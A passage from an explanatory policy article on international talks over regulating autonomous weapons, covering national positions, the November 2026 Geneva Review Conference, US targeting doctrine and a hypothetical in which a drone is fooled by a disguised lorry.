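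This is a sensible way to reduce the harm from deception, because it keeps autonomous weapons away from the targets that sensors are worst at judging. It doesn't make the remaining profiles harder to forge.

Russia accepts that human control is important but rejects a common standard for it. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control themselves, according to the UN transcript. He said there was no convincing case for new restrictions because the law of war already applies in full, and claimed autonomous weapons could reduce harm. That may be true of some weapons, such as a precise one that replaces heavy shelling. But letting each state decide what counts as control would make a requirement for human control almost impossible to enforce.

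Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and that it sought flexibility in how people exercise judgement. Other delegates' replies suggest what it wanted. Pakistan's delegate described an American proposal under which people would give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Israel's delegate referred to another American proposal, under which people would weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time. The second proposal is close to how lawyers already judge an attacker who was honestly deceived. Its weakness is that it sets a standard for excusing mistakes but does not require anyone to check for them.

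China supported the principle of human control more strongly than the measures that would put it into practice. Its delegate wanted to restore "human judgement and control" and called human control a core element. But he objected to limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and to a rule that a weapon could not change its own parameters without a person's authority.

Any rule on human approval of attacks would also be hard to verify. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting. Inspectors would need the weapon's records, which few armed forces would willingly hand over.

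### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the seventh of their five-yearly Review Conferences. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on "develop".

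The experts now have two years to work out an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding treaty is "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

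The experts must now produce something rather than only hold another round of discussion. But they start from a text that leaves out reliability, and the countries that opposed binding rules can still block such rules. Until at least 2028, national policy will probably have more influence than the talks in Geneva on whether a person looks at a target before an attack.

### American doctrine and the Pentagon's assurance

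Under the unpublished American targeting doctrine of April 2026, AI would initiate actions while people monitor it, according to Bloomberg. If "actions" includes weapon release, this is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The word could instead mean only earlier steps, such as sending a drone to look at a suspicious vehicle, in which case a person could still approve or refuse the attack.

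The Pentagon's reply, that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", has a similar gap. It may mean that a person approves every attack, or that a person decides to launch 50 drones, which then choose their own targets. If the Pentagon counts the launch as the critical decision, its reply would remain true even after the shift that the doctrine foresees. Directive 3000.09 permits either arrangement, and the report that the United States joined in adopting in Geneva probably does too.

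The Autonomous Warfare Command, the planned headquarters for the Pentagon's drone programmes, could require the same approval procedure for many kinds of drone and quickly warn every unit about a new deception. It could just as easily spread a lax procedure. Creating the command does not by itself determine whether a person approves each attack.

### One disguised lorry

Suppose a commander activates a drone at noon to spend an hour searching a road for missile launchers. Missile launchers are military by nature, and there were no civilians on the road that morning. At 12:20 enemy soldiers finish altering a civilian lorry to match the launcher's profile. The drone finds it at 12:40. Friendly soldiers on a nearby hill can see that the lorry is carrying furniture and could answer a question about it within a minute, and the drone has enough fuel to wait.

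The commander's side therefore has independent evidence and time. One test of each rule or policy is whether it would have put a person with that evidence and time between the drone's match and weapon release.

| Rule or policy | Would it have required such a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | No | The limits on target, area and time are all met |
| Norway's proposed addition | Only if someone reported the lorry | People must be able to act on a new judgement, but the drone need not ask for one |
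| ICRC's proposals | No | The drone is searching for a vehicle that is military by nature |
| Russia's position | Only if Russia's own rules did | Each state chooses its form of control |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Judgement at activation can be enough |
| AI acts, people monitor (April doctrine) | Not reliably | A supervisor may see only the drone's own picture |
| Pentagon's assurance | Perhaps | A person may approve the attack, but without any guarantee of evidence or time |

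Among the international proposals, Norway's wording comes closest to addressing this case. If the soldiers on the hill reported the lorry, the commander would need some way to stop the drone. But the soldiers have no reason to call unless they know that the drone is about to attack. Under the Pentagon's assurance, a person might be in the right place to intervene, but the lorry may still look like a launcher to that person if they see only the image that fooled the software.

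The result changes if the drone is searching for people. Suppose its profile describes armed fighters, and the enemy makes a farmer match it. The ICRC's proposed ban would rule out this drone, so the farmer's life would not depend on anyone detecting the trick. The ban would not save the lorry driver, because that drone was looking for a vehicle.
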